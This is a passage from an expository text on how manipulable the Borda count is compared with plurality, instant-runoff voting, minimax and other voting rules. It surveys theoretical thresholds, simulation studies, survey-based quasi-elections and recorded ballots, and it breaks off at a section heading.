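Some researchers have avoided probabilities by asking which sets of rankings make a rule safe from manipulation. Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi did this for Borda in *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*. They considered "rich" sets, in which every candidate comes first in at least one ranking. Without this requirement, a set could be safe for trivial reasons, such as containing only one ranking.

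They proved that Borda is safe from individual manipulation on a rich set, whatever the tie-breaking order, only if the set consists of one ranking and its cyclic permutations. These are the rankings obtained by repeatedly moving the last candidate to the top. For four candidates, one such set is

- A > B > C > D
- D > A > B > C
- C > D > A > B
- B > C > D > A

Every ranking in this set that puts A above D does so by three places, and every ranking that puts D above A does so by one. For any other pair, too, the gap depends only on which candidate is ranked higher. If a voter prefers x to the winner, any other ballot from the set that puts x above the winner does so by the same number of places as the sincere one, so the voter gains nothing by switching.

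Such a set of cyclic permutations contains only m of the m! possible rankings, or 5 of 120 for five candidates. It is also the kind of set that produces majority cycles, so the preferences that make Borda safe from manipulation are the ones under which majority comparisons work worst. Restricting voters to preferences along a left–right line doesn't prevent manipulation, because the rankings this allows aren't a set of cyclic permutations. Under Borda, some voter can therefore still gain by misreporting their ranking for at least one tie-breaking order.

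Barbie and colleagues also show that a well-chosen tie-breaking order can protect a few other sets. Their example contains A > B > C > D, B > A > D > C, C > D > A > B and D > C > B > A, with ties broken alphabetically. Each ballot gives A and D 3 points between them, and B and C the other 3. Suppose A is winning and a C > D > A > B voter tries to elect D by voting D > C > B > A. This takes a point from A and gives one each to D and B. Whenever D would catch up with A, B does at least as well as D and wins any tie between them, so the voter ends up with B, their last choice.

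The proofs for these safe sets assume that voters' sincere rankings all come from the set and that voters can submit only rankings from it. In an ordinary election, a voter who ranks A > B > C can vote A > C > B whether or not anyone sincerely holds that ranking. For the theorem to apply, the organisers would have to reject almost every possible ballot.

Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, take another approach, which needs no random model. They object that manipulation indices, such as those of Nitzan (1985) and Kelly (1993), depend on the choice of model and usually come from simulations with particular numbers of voters and candidates. They instead use a definition that Pathak and Sönmez proposed for matching problems such as assigning pupils to schools. Under this definition, one rule is more manipulable than another if it can be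 manipulated in every profile where the other can. Teplova and Ianovski treat a voting profile as manipulable if a single voter can gain by voting strategically.

Two profiles with three voters are enough to show why this fails to rank Borda against plurality. Ties are again broken alphabetically.

- The voters rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > B > A. Plurality produces a three-way tie and elects A, but the third voter can elect B by ranking B first. Borda elects B with 4 points, and nobody can gain by changing their ballot.
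- Two voters rank B > A > C and one ranks A > B > C. Plurality elects B, and the third voter can do nothing about it. Under Borda, B leads A by 5 points to 4, and the third voter can bury B to create a tie at 4, which A wins.

Neither rule is manipulable at every profile where the other is. Teplova and Ianovski prove that the same is true throughout two families of rules. Rules in the first family give one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. The second family is the truncated Borda counts, which give k points for first place, k − 1 for second and so on, with nothing below place k. Plurality is the truncated count with k = 1, and the full Borda count has k = m − 1. The one exception they found is that with only two voters, a truncated count becomes more manipulable as k increases, though this ordering doesn't extend to the full Borda count.

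Comparing how manipulable these rules are therefore requires counting profiles or weighting them, and the result depends on which profiles we assume are likely.

### Exact rates under impartial anonymous culture

Under impartial anonymous culture, large leads are common when there are few candidates, so the share of elections that a coalition can manipulate can settle below 100%. With three candidates, this share can be calculated exactly.

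With three candidates there are six rankings, so a very large electorate can be described by the share of voters with each ranking. These six shares add up to 1, and each combination of them is a point in a five-dimensional solid. Because Borda scores are sums, every condition for manipulation is a linear inequality in the shares, and the manipulable profiles fill a region with flat sides. Since all points are equally likely, the manipulability rate is the volume of that region divided by the volume of the whole solid.

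Lepelley and Mbih derived such conditions for plurality, Favardin, Lepelley and Serais for Borda, and Lepelley and Valognes for anti-plurality. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy obtained matching rates for three candidates from their own conditions, which work for any number of candidates. The volumes become very hard to calculate with four or more candidates, so Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy estimated them by drawing eight million random points for four candidates and 800,000 for five.

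| Candidates | Borda | Plurality | Anti-plurality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (exact) | 50.25% | 29.17% | 51.85% |
| 4 (estimated) | 95.65% | 87.38% | 87.13% |
| 5 (estimated) | 99.76% | 99.51% | 97.15% |

With three candidates, a coalition can change the result in half of Borda elections but fewer than a third of plurality elections. A single voter, by contrast, can change the result more often under plurality than under Borda. The four-candidate estimates are quite accurate, judging by the one for plurality, which is close to the exact rate of 87.28% that El Ouafdi and colleagues had already calculated. With five candidates, Borda and plurality differ by a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to mean much.

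Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy also separated the rates by which candidate the coalition supports. With three candidates, a coalition under Borda can elect the runner-up in 47.71% of profiles and the last-placed candidate in 9.71%. These figures add up to more than the overall rate of 50.25% because in about 7% of profiles either candidate could win, depending on which coalition acted. Under plurality, a coalition can elect the last-placed candidate more often, in 15.63% of profiles. The candidate with the lowest Borda score can be elected in 43% of profiles when there are four candidates and in almost 98% when there are five.

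The model is largely responsible for the seemingly absurd result that voters could nearly always elect the least successful of five candidates under the Borda count. The table below compares the standard deviation of the difference between two candidates' Borda scores with the number of points a full coalition can typically move, both in points per voter.

| Candidates | Typical difference between two candidates | Points a coalition can move |
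| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With three candidates, the number of points the coalition can move is similar to the difference in scores, and the manipulation rate is close to 50%. With five, the coalition can typically move five times the difference. Part of this change is a real property of Borda, since additional candidates let strategic voters move more points. The rest occurs because the differences shrink as the number of rankings grows, which happens under impartial anonymous culture but needn't happen in a real election. These shrinking differences also make the rates for plurality and anti-plurality rise steeply.

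All of these rates assume that voters outside the coalition do not respond to the manipulation. According to Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy, Favardin and Lepelley (2006) also considered cases in which those voters do respond, and this considerably changed both the rates and the ranking of the rules.

### Elections with one stronger candidate

In the perturbed culture model, the size of the lead can be set independently of the number of candidates, because θ alone determines the extra weight of the favoured ranking. A and B denote the first and second candidates in that ranking. Durand used this model in 2025 to study plurality, the two-round runoff and instant-runoff voting, and in 2026 extended the analysis to Borda and most other rules that use rankings.

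In a large electorate the random rankings cancel out, so A's lead over B comes entirely from the favoured ranking. Each voter who holds it gives A one point more than B, which makes

A's lead = θ points per voter

None of these voters will help B, because they all prefer A. The coalition has to come from the voters with random rankings, who make up 1 − θ of the electorate. As calculated above, a random electorate can move (m − 2)/3 points per voter, so here

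the coalition can move (1 − θ)(m − 2)/3 points per voter

The manipulation can succeed if the second quantity is larger than the first:

(1 − θ)(m − 2)/3 > θ, which means θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1)

This is Durand's threshold for Borda. B is the coalition's best hope, since every other candidate is further behind A on the favoured ballots.

The proof also has to show that no third candidate overtakes B. If θ is above one third, all the manipulators can cast the same ballot, with B first, A last and the rest in the reverse of the favoured order. If θ is smaller, that ballot would help the weakest candidates too much, so some manipulators list the middle candidates in the favoured order instead.

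In an example with five candidates, 100 voters and θ = 0.2, 40 voters prefer B to A. If 30 of them vote B > E > D > C > A and the other 10 vote B > C > D > E > A, the expected scores change as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere ballots | 240 | 220 | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| After the manipulation | 200 | 260 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The three other candidates tie, well behind B. The coalition doesn't need all 40 members. A leads by 20 points, and a voter who ranks B directly above A can narrow that lead by 3, so seven such voters are enough. As θ approaches the threshold, which is 0.5 for five candidates, the necessary share rises until every voter who prefers B to A has to take part. Manipulation becomes impossible at the threshold, but a coalition may find it very difficult well before that.

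The change at the threshold is abrupt in a large electorate. By the law of large numbers, the actual shares of the rankings are almost certainly close to their expected values. The manipulability rate therefore tends to 100% below the threshold and to zero above it as the electorate grows. Durand calls this a phase transition, by analogy with a magnet losing its magnetism above a certain temperature. He proves that the rate approaches its limit exponentially fast. In his simulations of plurality with four candidates, the curve becomes steadily steeper as the electorate grows from 1 voter to 256.

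The table gives the thresholds for the main rules. A lower threshold is better because a smaller advantage for the leading candidate is then enough to prevent manipulation.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | Limit for very many candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Two-round runoff | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
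| Nanson, Baldwin | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Black's rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Coombs | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Anti-plurality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ten candidates, A needs a very large advantage to be safe under Borda. At the threshold of 0.73, about 75% of voters rank A first, and A beats B head to head by 86% to 14%.

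### Why extra candidates hurt Borda so much

Each additional candidate gives the coalition another (1 − θ)/3 points per voter, because its members can rank the new candidate between B and A. A's lead over B stays at θ however many candidates join, because the voters with the favoured ranking still put B directly below A. With enough candidates, the coalition can therefore overcome that lead.

The other rules limit this effect in different ways. Under plurality, a coalition for B can collect at most the (1 − θ)/2 of voters who prefer B to A. A keeps θ + (1 − θ)/m first places. Setting these equal gives the threshold

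θ = (m − 2)/(3m − 2)

Adding candidates reduces A's share of the random first places, but A always keeps the share θ that comes from the favoured ranking. Even with very many candidates, A is safe once θ exceeds one third.

Under minimax, only three candidates matter at a time. To defeat A, the coalition must make A's result against some third candidate at least as bad as B's result against A. The voters who rank A above both B and the third candidate vote sincerely, and they make up θ + (1 − θ)/3 of the electorate. B's support against A is (1 − θ)/2. The first share is larger if θ is above 1/7, whatever the number of candidates.

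Under Black's rule, the coalition must first make A, the sincere Condorcet winner, appear to lose to a third candidate. This is impossible if A is a resistant Condorcet winner, with more than half of the voters ranking A above both B and that candidate. The condition θ + (1 − θ)/3 > 1/2 gives a threshold of 1/4, again for any number of candidates. Borda has the same threshold with three candidates, so the need to make A appear to lose makes no difference in the limit. With ten candidates, it prevents manipulation for θ between 0.25 and 0.73, where Borda is vulnerable.

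Under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules, the coalition has to get A eliminated by pushing A's Borda score down to the average of the remaining candidates or lower. Under Borda, it only has to put A behind B, which is much easier, as it can raise B's score at the same time.

Instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero because of what Durand calls a "super Condorcet winner", a candidate who has more than an average share of first places whenever the contest is reduced to a smaller set of candidates that includes them. In the perturbed culture, A's expected share among any k remaining candidates is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is above the average of 1/k for any positive θ. Suppose a coalition wants to elect B. While B is still in the race, every voter whose highest remaining choice is A prefers A to B and so votes sincerely. A therefore keeps an above-average share and can't be eliminated while B remains.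 For any fixed positive θ, the manipulability rate tends to zero as the electorate grows.

Anti-plurality is at the other extreme because the model gives extra last places only to the bottom candidate, so all the others are nearly tied under this rule, even if θ is close to 1. As a result, a slight preference for one ranking raises the limiting rate for anti-plurality with three candidates from 50% under impartial culture to 100%.

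Borda's thresholds also depend on a special feature of the model, though less completely. All the voters who hold the favoured ranking put B immediately below A, which gives A the smallest possible lead over the runner-up. Suppose instead that these voters agreed only on putting A first and ranked the others at random. Each would then give A an average of m/2 points more than B, and the same calculation would produce a threshold of

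θ = 2(m − 2)/(5m − 4)

That is 0.18 for three candidates, 0.29 for five and 0.35 for ten, with a limit of 0.40. The thresholds for plurality, minimax and instant-runoff voting would not change. Borda would still be more vulnerable than those three, but by much less. How much extra candidates harm Borda therefore depends on whether the winner's supporters agree on who comes second, as they often would if a party nominated two similar candidates.

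The thresholds predict the order of the rules by manipulability for a given number of candidates, not how often each rule can be manipulated. A threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of all elections are manipulable, because that share depends on how often the leading candidate's advantage is larger than 0.5. Durand found that the order in film ratings and recorded ballots closely matches the predicted one, with a few exceptions such as Coombs.

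## Simulated electorates and opinion surveys

A computer can estimate manipulability rates for elections with too many candidates for exact calculation. It draws a random electorate, finds the sincere winner, and searches for a group of voters who, by voting insincerely, could have elected a candidate they all prefer. After thousands of repetitions, the share of successful searches estimates the rate.

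In 1985, the political scientist John Chamberlin compared the manipulability of Borda, plurality, instant-runoff voting and Coombs in simulated four-candidate elections. He used both impartial culture and a spatial model. Green-Armytage reports that under both models, Borda was the most manipulable of the four rules and instant-runoff voting the least.

Chamberlin also estimated the average size of the smallest coalition that can change the result. In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko credit him with introducing this measure but identify a flaw in it. With three candidates, a positional rule that makes second place worth almost as much as first can score arbitrarily high, because changing its result takes a very large coalition in some elections. They therefore suggest counting only the voters needed to close the gap between the winner and the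 runner-up, the measure that favours Borda with three or four candidates.

Saari's *Susceptibility to manipulation* contrasts Chamberlin's results with his own finding in Borda's favour. It also proves that for any positional rule, some distribution of preferences makes it the least manipulable. A ranking of rules from one kind of electorate may therefore not hold for another, so it is worth testing several kinds.

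### Eight rules and three kinds of electorate

Green-Armytage tested Borda, plurality, the two-round runoff, instant-runoff voting, Coombs, minimax, approval and range, with three to six candidates. He took his electorates from a spatial model, impartial culture, and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters.

In that survey, respondents rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage used 21,474 responses from presidential election years between 1968 and 2008. Respondents rated between 7 and 12 politicians, depending on the year, and he treated every set of three, four, five or six of them as an imaginary election. That gave him 931 elections with three candidates and between 1,500 and 1,900 for each larger number of candidates. Respondents counted as voters in an election if they gave each of its candidates a different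 rating. He calculated the manipulability rate separately for each year and then averaged the years, so a year with many politicians didn't dominate the result.

The nine-voter example from earlier, in which A wins and five voters prefer B, shows how his program for Borda searches for harmless rivals:

1. All five put B first, which gives B 15 points. The other four voters give 7 points to A, 8 to C and 9 to D.
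2. Second place on five ballots is worth 10 points. That would take every rival past B, so none of them is harmless yet.
3. The program switches the group's ballots, one at a time, to ranking A, C and D joint last. It treats a tie as the average of all the possible orders, so each of the three gets 1 point from such a ballot.
4. After three of these ballots A has 10 points, and second place on the remaining two would bring A only to 14. A is now harmless and goes second on both.
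5. C goes third on those two ballots and D last. The final scores are 15 for B, 14 for A, 13 for C and 12 for D, so the program counts the election as manipulable.

The table gives the coalitional manipulability rates for the American survey.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | 6 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coombs | 65.7% | 90.3% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Range | 58.7% | 80.5% | 89.1% | 92.8% |
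| Approval | 57.8% | 78.6% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| Borda | 55.3% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| Plurality | 28.9% | 50.5% | 62.3% | 69.6% |
| Minimax | 28.0% | 41.3% | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| Two-round runoff | 3.0% | 9.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 3.1% | 7.9% | 13.2% | 22.1% |

With three candidates, a coalition could change the result in more than half of the Borda elections, nearly twice as many as under plurality and about eighteen times as many as under instant-runoff voting. With six candidates, few Borda elections were safe. Borda was about as vulnerable as range and approval voting. Range was slightly more vulnerable for every number of candidates, while approval was slightly more vulnerable with three or four candidates and slightly less with five or six. Coombs was the most vulnerable throughout, because a coalition only has to rank last the candidate it wants to eliminate.

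### How much the source of the voters matters

The next table compares the survey's rates with those from the two random models, which used 99 voters. In the spatial model, voters and candidates differ on either one issue or four.

| Rule | Candidates | Survey | Spatial, one issue | Spatial, four issues | Impartial culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | 3 | 55% | 51% | 45% | 99% |
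| Borda | 6 | 92% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Plurality | 3 | 29% | 28% | 21% | 95% |
| Plurality | 6 | 70% | 85% | 74% | 100% |
| Minimax | 3 | 28% | 15% | 20% | 95% |
| Minimax | 6 | 57% | 74% | 49% | 100% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 3 | 3% | 17% | 3% | 16% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 6 | 22% | 73% | 19% | 59% |

The survey of Americans' opinions of Nixon, Reagan and Clinton gives results close to those of the four-issue model, even though the model uses random points. Sampling error in the simulated figures is at most about one percentage point, too small to explain the differences between the columns.

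Under impartial culture, the results depend heavily on the number of voters. With three candidates and nine voters, the rates are 59% for Borda, 39% for plurality and 14% for instant-runoff voting, not far from the survey's rates. With 999 voters, Borda, plurality, minimax, Coombs, approval and range all reach 100%, while instant-runoff voting reaches only 17%.

The one-issue model removes most of the advantage of instant-runoff voting. With three candidates, minimax does slightly better, and with six, instant-runoff voting, minimax and the two-round runoff all have rates between 71% and 74%. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014), which tested 22 rules, similarly found that instant-runoff voting and its variants were generally the most resistant, but apparently not when all preferences followed a single line. Durand also describes instant-runoff voting as consistently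 the best of the classical rules in earlier studies, whether they used random profiles or data.

Under Borda, by contrast, having only one issue does not make elections harder to manipulate. With six candidates, a coalition could change the result in 99.8% of one-issue elections, compared with 84.5% of elections with sixteen issues. A likely reason is that two neighbouring candidates near the centre are next to each other on most ballots, which makes burying especially effective in a large field.

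Lepelley and Valognes (2003) and Favardin and Lepelley (2006), both cited by Green-Armytage, found much the same order with different random models. Both ranked the rules, from least to most manipulable, as instant-runoff voting, minimax, plurality, Coombs and Borda. The finding that Borda is more manipulable than plurality and minimax is therefore fairly robust. How it compares with Coombs, approval and range depends on the voters.

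### Does manipulation require a complicated plan?

In the nine-voter example, the strategy fails if all five voters are given the same instruction. If most manipulable elections were like that, Borda's high rates of manipulability would matter little in practice. Green-Armytage therefore also tested the crude strategy of ranking the challenger first and the sincere winner last.

The crude strategy worked in 99% of the manipulable Borda elections from the American survey, 99% of those from impartial culture and 92% of those from the spatial model. Under instant-runoff voting, it worked in only 60% to 77% of manipulable elections, probably because many of the remaining cases need a push-over.

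Complexity does little to protect the Borda count from strategic voting. To succeed, voters still need to know who would otherwise win and which challenger to support, and enough of them have to vote strategically.

The crude strategy is also much quicker to test, so Green-Armytage could use it for elections with more candidates. In the four-issue spatial model with ten candidates, the strategy succeeded in 98% of elections under Borda, 96% under plurality, 59% under minimax and 21% under instant-runoff voting. With twenty candidates, its success rate reached 50% even under instant-runoff voting. These are minimum rates, since a cleverer strategy might work where the crude one fails.

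### Burying and compromising separately

Green-Armytage then tested the two halves of the crude strategy separately. In one test, everyone who preferred the challenger raised the challenger to first place and changed nothing else. In the other, they only moved the sincere winner to last place. The table shows how often each tactic worked in the survey elections.

| Rule | Compromising, 3 candidates | Compromising, 6 candidates | Burying, 3 candidates | Burying, 6 candidates |
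| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | 20% | 65% | 30% | 54% |
| Plurality | 29% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax | 1% | 6% | 21% | 33% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 2% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Coombs | 0 | 0 | 65% | 98% |
| Approval | 22% | 55% | 50% | 83% |
| Range | 22% | 64% | 45% | 87% |

Reformers often recommend replacing plurality so that voters no longer have to abandon their favourite for a candidate with a better chance. On these figures, Borda does little to help with six candidates, because compromising works almost as often as under plurality. It does better in the four-issue spatial model, where the rates are 36% for Borda and 72% for plurality. In both cases, Borda can also give voters a reason to try burying, which plurality never does.

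With three candidates, the two Borda rates add up to about 50%, but the overall rate is 55%. In at least one election in twenty, therefore, neither tactic is enough by itself. A small example shows how they support each other. Suppose 60 voters divide equally among the six possible rankings of A, B and C. Each candidate has 60 points, and a tie-break elects A. The voters who prefer B to A have these options:

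| What they do | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bury A | 50 | 60 | 70 | C |
| Raise B to first place | 60 | 70 | 50 | B |
| Both | 50 | 70 | 60 | B |

Burying alone gives ten points to C, who was tied with B and now wins. If the C > B > A voters also compromise, C loses those ten points. This is why burying alone does so badly in nearly tied elections. Under impartial culture with 29 voters and three candidates, burying alone succeeded in 23% of Borda elections, against 49% for compromising and 84% for the best available strategy.

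The burying rates also somewhat underestimate how often the tactic could work. In the test, all of the challenger's supporters bury at once, so it misses elections in which burying works only if some of them don't do it.

### When the other side can respond

Green-Armytage also considered what happens when the winner's supporters can respond. He asked whether any set of ballots, sincere or not, would be stable, meaning that no coalition could gain by changing its members' ballots. He states, without giving the proofs, that when there is a sincere Condorcet winner, such a set always exists under the other seven rules but may not exist under Borda.

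Suppose that in an election between A, B and C, 51 voters rank A first and 49 rank A last. However A's supporters vote, A gets at most 102 points. They must also give B and C 51 points between them, so one of the two receives at least 26. The 49 opponents can all put that candidate first, for a total of at least 124 points, and defeat A. But if B or C is winning, A's supporters can always elect A by adjusting their ballots to the opponents' votes, so one side or the other always has a reason to change.

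With 58 supporters instead of 51, A could be safe. They would give A 116 points and B and C 29 each, and the other 42 voters could raise either rival to at most 113. So under Borda, the ability to respond protects a strong majority if its members coordinate, but it does not protect a narrow one.

### Candidates who enter in order to lose

Candidates can also act strategically. Green-Armytage measured how often a candidate who could not win might enter a race and change the winner to someone they preferred, assuming that all voters were sincere. Borda was the most vulnerable of the six rules he tested for this. In the four-issue spatial model with two candidates already standing, a single potential entrant could change the result this way in 1.5% of Borda elections, and at least one of 35 potential entrants could do so in 13.9%. With 35 potential entrants, the rate was 7.1% for Coombs, 3.0%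 for plurality, 1.0% for minimax and 0.4% for instant-runoff voting. Under Borda, an entrant who resembles an existing candidate can help that candidate win. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so that A wins. If a second candidate from B's party joins and everyone ranks the newcomer just below B, A has 120 points and B wins with 140. Under plurality, such a newcomer can only take votes from B. Losing candidates had little reason to withdraw under Borda. With 35 candidates standing, one of them could improve the result by leaving in under 3% of Borda elections, compared with 65% under plurality.

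### Fifty-four rules and the German surveys

Green-Armytage and colleagues extended this work to 54 voting rules but kept to three candidates. Their main source was the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which Germans rate politicians on a scale from −5 to 5. They used 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, usually with about a thousand respondents each. They treated every set of three politicians in a survey as an election, which produced 126,637 elections.

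For each rule, they calculated the share of elections in which no coalition could change the result, and the share in which sincere voting elected the candidate with the greatest total utility, treating the ratings as utilities. The table gives both for the main rules.

| Rule | No coalition can change the result | Elects the candidate with the greatest total utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting | 98.0% | 94.5% |
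| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Baldwin | 84.4% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Black's rule | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Approval | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Range, with each voter using the full scale | 70.3% | 95.5% |
| Coombs | 65.7% | 94.9% |
| Borda | 62.3% | 95.4% |
| Anti-plurality | 55.1% | 87.7% |

Borda's manipulability rate is therefore 38%, well below the 55% from the American survey. The two surveys cover different politicians and voters, but the treatment of ties may also contribute to the gap. Green-Armytage left out anyone who gave two of the candidates the same rating. The later study kept these people and split their votes evenly between the possible rankings. A voter who likes two candidates equally has no reason to help one replace the other, so including such voters makes manipulating coalitions smaller.

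Borda was more exposed to strategic voting than Coombs, range and approval in the German elections, but slightly less exposed than all three in the American elections with three candidates. In both surveys, all four rules were more exposed than plurality, which was far more exposed than instant-runoff voting.

Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the analysis with American survey data, two spatial models, impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture. Across the 54 rules, the German resistance scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the American scores and 0.98 with those from impartial anonymous culture, but only 0.57 with those from impartial culture. The researchers regard impartial culture and the one-issue spatial model as the least realistic of their six sources. In the one-issue model, only the two candidates at the ends of the line can be anyone's last choice, which does not match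 elections for public office.

Surveys have a clear advantage over random models because the ratings are real people's opinions of real politicians, and the respondents had nothing obvious to gain by lying. Green-Armytage and colleagues call the resulting elections "quasi-empirical" because the contests never took place. Many of them never would have, since the method uses every possible set of three politicians, including some sets drawn entirely from one party. In real elections, parties choose whom to nominate, partly with the voting rule in mind. The electorate in each contest also includes only respondents who rated all three politicians, which leaves out people who had not heard of one of them.

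The number of elections also overstates how much evidence there is. A survey covering 21 politicians yields 1,330 elections, all from the same respondents, while one covering four yields only four. The same politicians reappear month after month. The close agreement between the German and American results is therefore better evidence than the six-figure sample size. We can't learn from either survey whether voters would have noticed their opportunities, since nobody was campaigning, publishing polls for these contests or casting a ballot.

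### Why a Condorcet check cannot make Borda easier to manipulate

Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that adding a Condorcet check to the Borda count, as Black's rule does, never makes a safe election manipulable, for any number of candidates. This holds even though strategic voters under Black's rule could try to create or destroy a Condorcet winner as well as change the Borda scores.

The proof starts from the fact that a majority can elect any candidate under Borda if it knows how everyone else is voting. For each minority ballot, one member of the majority submits the exact reverse, so the two ballots together give every candidate m − 1 points. This leaves at least one majority ballot, and the remaining members decide the election by ranking their candidate first.

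Now suppose that A is the sincere Borda winner and that no coalition can change this.

1. No majority prefers any rival to A, because that majority could then have elected the rival.
2. So no rival can be the sincere Condorcet winner. Either A is the Condorcet winner or, because of a head-to-head tie, there is none. Black's rule elects A in both cases.
3. Suppose the voters who prefer B to A try to elect B under Black's rule. They can't make B the Condorcet winner, because they already rank B above A and are not a majority.
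4. Their only other hope is to leave the ballots without a Condorcet winner and have B win on Borda scores. But we assumed that they can't make B win on Borda scores.

Every election that a coalition can manipulate under Black's rule is therefore also manipulable under Borda. The same argument works for any rule under which an informed majority can always get its way, including plurality, Coombs, approval and range. It fails for anti-plurality, because a majority can't always elect its candidate under that rule. If 40 of 100 voters put A last, the other 60 have only 60 last places to divide between B and C, so at least one of them gets 30 or fewer and beats A.

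The theorem doesn't establish how much the check reduces manipulability. In the German elections, the check lowered the manipulability rate from 38% to 23%, or by about two-fifths. Durand's perturbed culture gives no reason to expect such a difference, because Borda and Black's rule have the same threshold in that model with three candidates. Baldwin's rule, which eliminates candidates by their Borda scores, does better than the check, with a rate of only 16%.

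Borda's main advantage in these results is the quality of the winners it elects when voters are sincere. It elected the candidate with the greatest total utility in 95.4% of the German elections, more often than any of the other ten positional rules that Green-Armytage and colleagues tested, and five percentage points more often than plurality. But Black's rule came within 0.2 points of Borda. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting reached 95.2%, and coalitions could change only 2% of its results. Green-Armytage and colleagues prefer this last rule to Borda for most purposes, partly because the utility figures assume sincere voting and are less reliable for a rule that often gives voters reasons to vote insincerely.

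## Recorded ballots and film ratings

Recorded ballots come from actual votes, unlike the contests built from surveys. Researchers have also used film ratings, which provide many rankings. In both cases, they assume each ranking is sincere and search for a coalition that could have changed the result.

When a search of ballots from a real election finds a strategy that would have worked, some voters missed a chance to get a result they preferred. *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2016) gives an example from the French presidential election of 2002, which used a two-round runoff. Left-wing voters discovered only afterwards that if they had united behind the main left-wing candidate, they could probably have stopped the main right-wing candidate from winning.

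### The psychologists' elections and Tideman's collection

In 1984, John Chamberlin, Jerry Cohen and Clyde Coombs published a study of five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, by Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, summarises its findings. Each election had between 11,000 and 15,000 ballots, and none contained a majority cycle. Of the six voting rules studied, only plurality regularly produced a different winner from the others. Durand and colleagues cite the 1984 study among those that found instant-runoff voting to be one of the least manipulable rules.

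A 1981 paper by the economist Nicolaus Tideman compared voting rules by the share of the electorate needed to change a result. According to Samuel Merrill's account, which Rob LeG quotes in a mailing-list message, Borda and plurality were the most manipulable on this measure, and instant-runoff voting and a Condorcet rule adapted from Dodgson were the least. Tideman averaged the shares with the harmonic mean, which gives small values the most weight. If overturning one election takes 2% of voters and overturning another takes 50%, the harmonic mean is about 4%, while the ordinary average is 26%. A rule therefore does badly if a tiny group could change even some of its results.

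Tideman's 2006 book, *Collective Decisions and Voting*, used 87 recorded elections to score 25 rules for resistance to strategy, on a scale from 0 to 10. Warren Smith, who campaigns for range voting, reviewed the book and quotes scores of 6.3 for plurality, 4.0 for range and 3.9 for approval, the lowest of all. The measure tests one group of like-minded voters at a time, assuming that they know all the other ballots and all switch to the same new ballot. Smith objects that real voters must decide before the result is known, and that several groups may act at once. He adds that under Borda and instant-runoff voting a group sometimes has to split its votes between different ballots, which the measure doesn't allow. This probably matters little for Borda, since one simple instruction was enough in almost all the manipulable survey elections.

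Tideman replied that his strategy scores were flawed for a different reason. Most of the 87 elections had used the single transferable vote, under which strategic voting is difficult, and most had filled several seats. He would have preferred a broader sample of single-winner elections, including some in which strategy mattered more.

Many of Tideman's ballots are now in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and later researchers have tested them with better software. Durand's doctoral thesis, *Vers des modes de scrutin moins manipulables* (2015), analysed 168 votes with 3 to 14 candidates, 75 of them from Tideman's collection. The others include city elections in the United States, Scottish council elections, votes of the Debian software project, and two wine tastings. The English version, *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, gives average coalitional manipulability rates of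 9% for instant-runoff voting, 37% for the two-round runoff, and between 56% and 58% for minimax. Borda is in the worst group, with a rate close to 90% or higher.

These averages weight every election equally, so even if all the elections that were safe under Borda came from Tideman's collection, a coalition could still have changed the result in roughly three quarters of his 75 elections.

The thesis also compares the rules vote by vote. Durand broke ties at random 100 times for each vote, so each rule has a manipulability rate for each vote. Borda's rate was higher than plurality's in 29% of the votes and lower in 1%. It was higher than minimax's in 45% and never lower. Borda did slightly better than Coombs, with a lower rate in 9% of the votes and a higher rate in 1%. It did about as well as range and approval voting.

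One of the 168 votes shows how vulnerable Borda can be even when there is a clear winner. At a computing conference in 2012, participants cast 57 ballots to choose the best of five papers. Paper A beat each of the others head to head, and almost every rule elected it. After random tie-breaking, A had an average Borda score of 147 and the runner-up, B, had 117. On average, 21.5 voters preferred B to A, so each had to narrow the 30-point gap by about 1.4 points for B to catch up. With five candidates, a voter who sincerely ranks B directly above A can narrow it by three points by putting B first and A last. Durand broke the ties at random 10,000 times. Borda was manipulable in nearly all of these trials, and instant-runoff voting in fewer than 1%.

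### How many voters it takes to elect the runner-up

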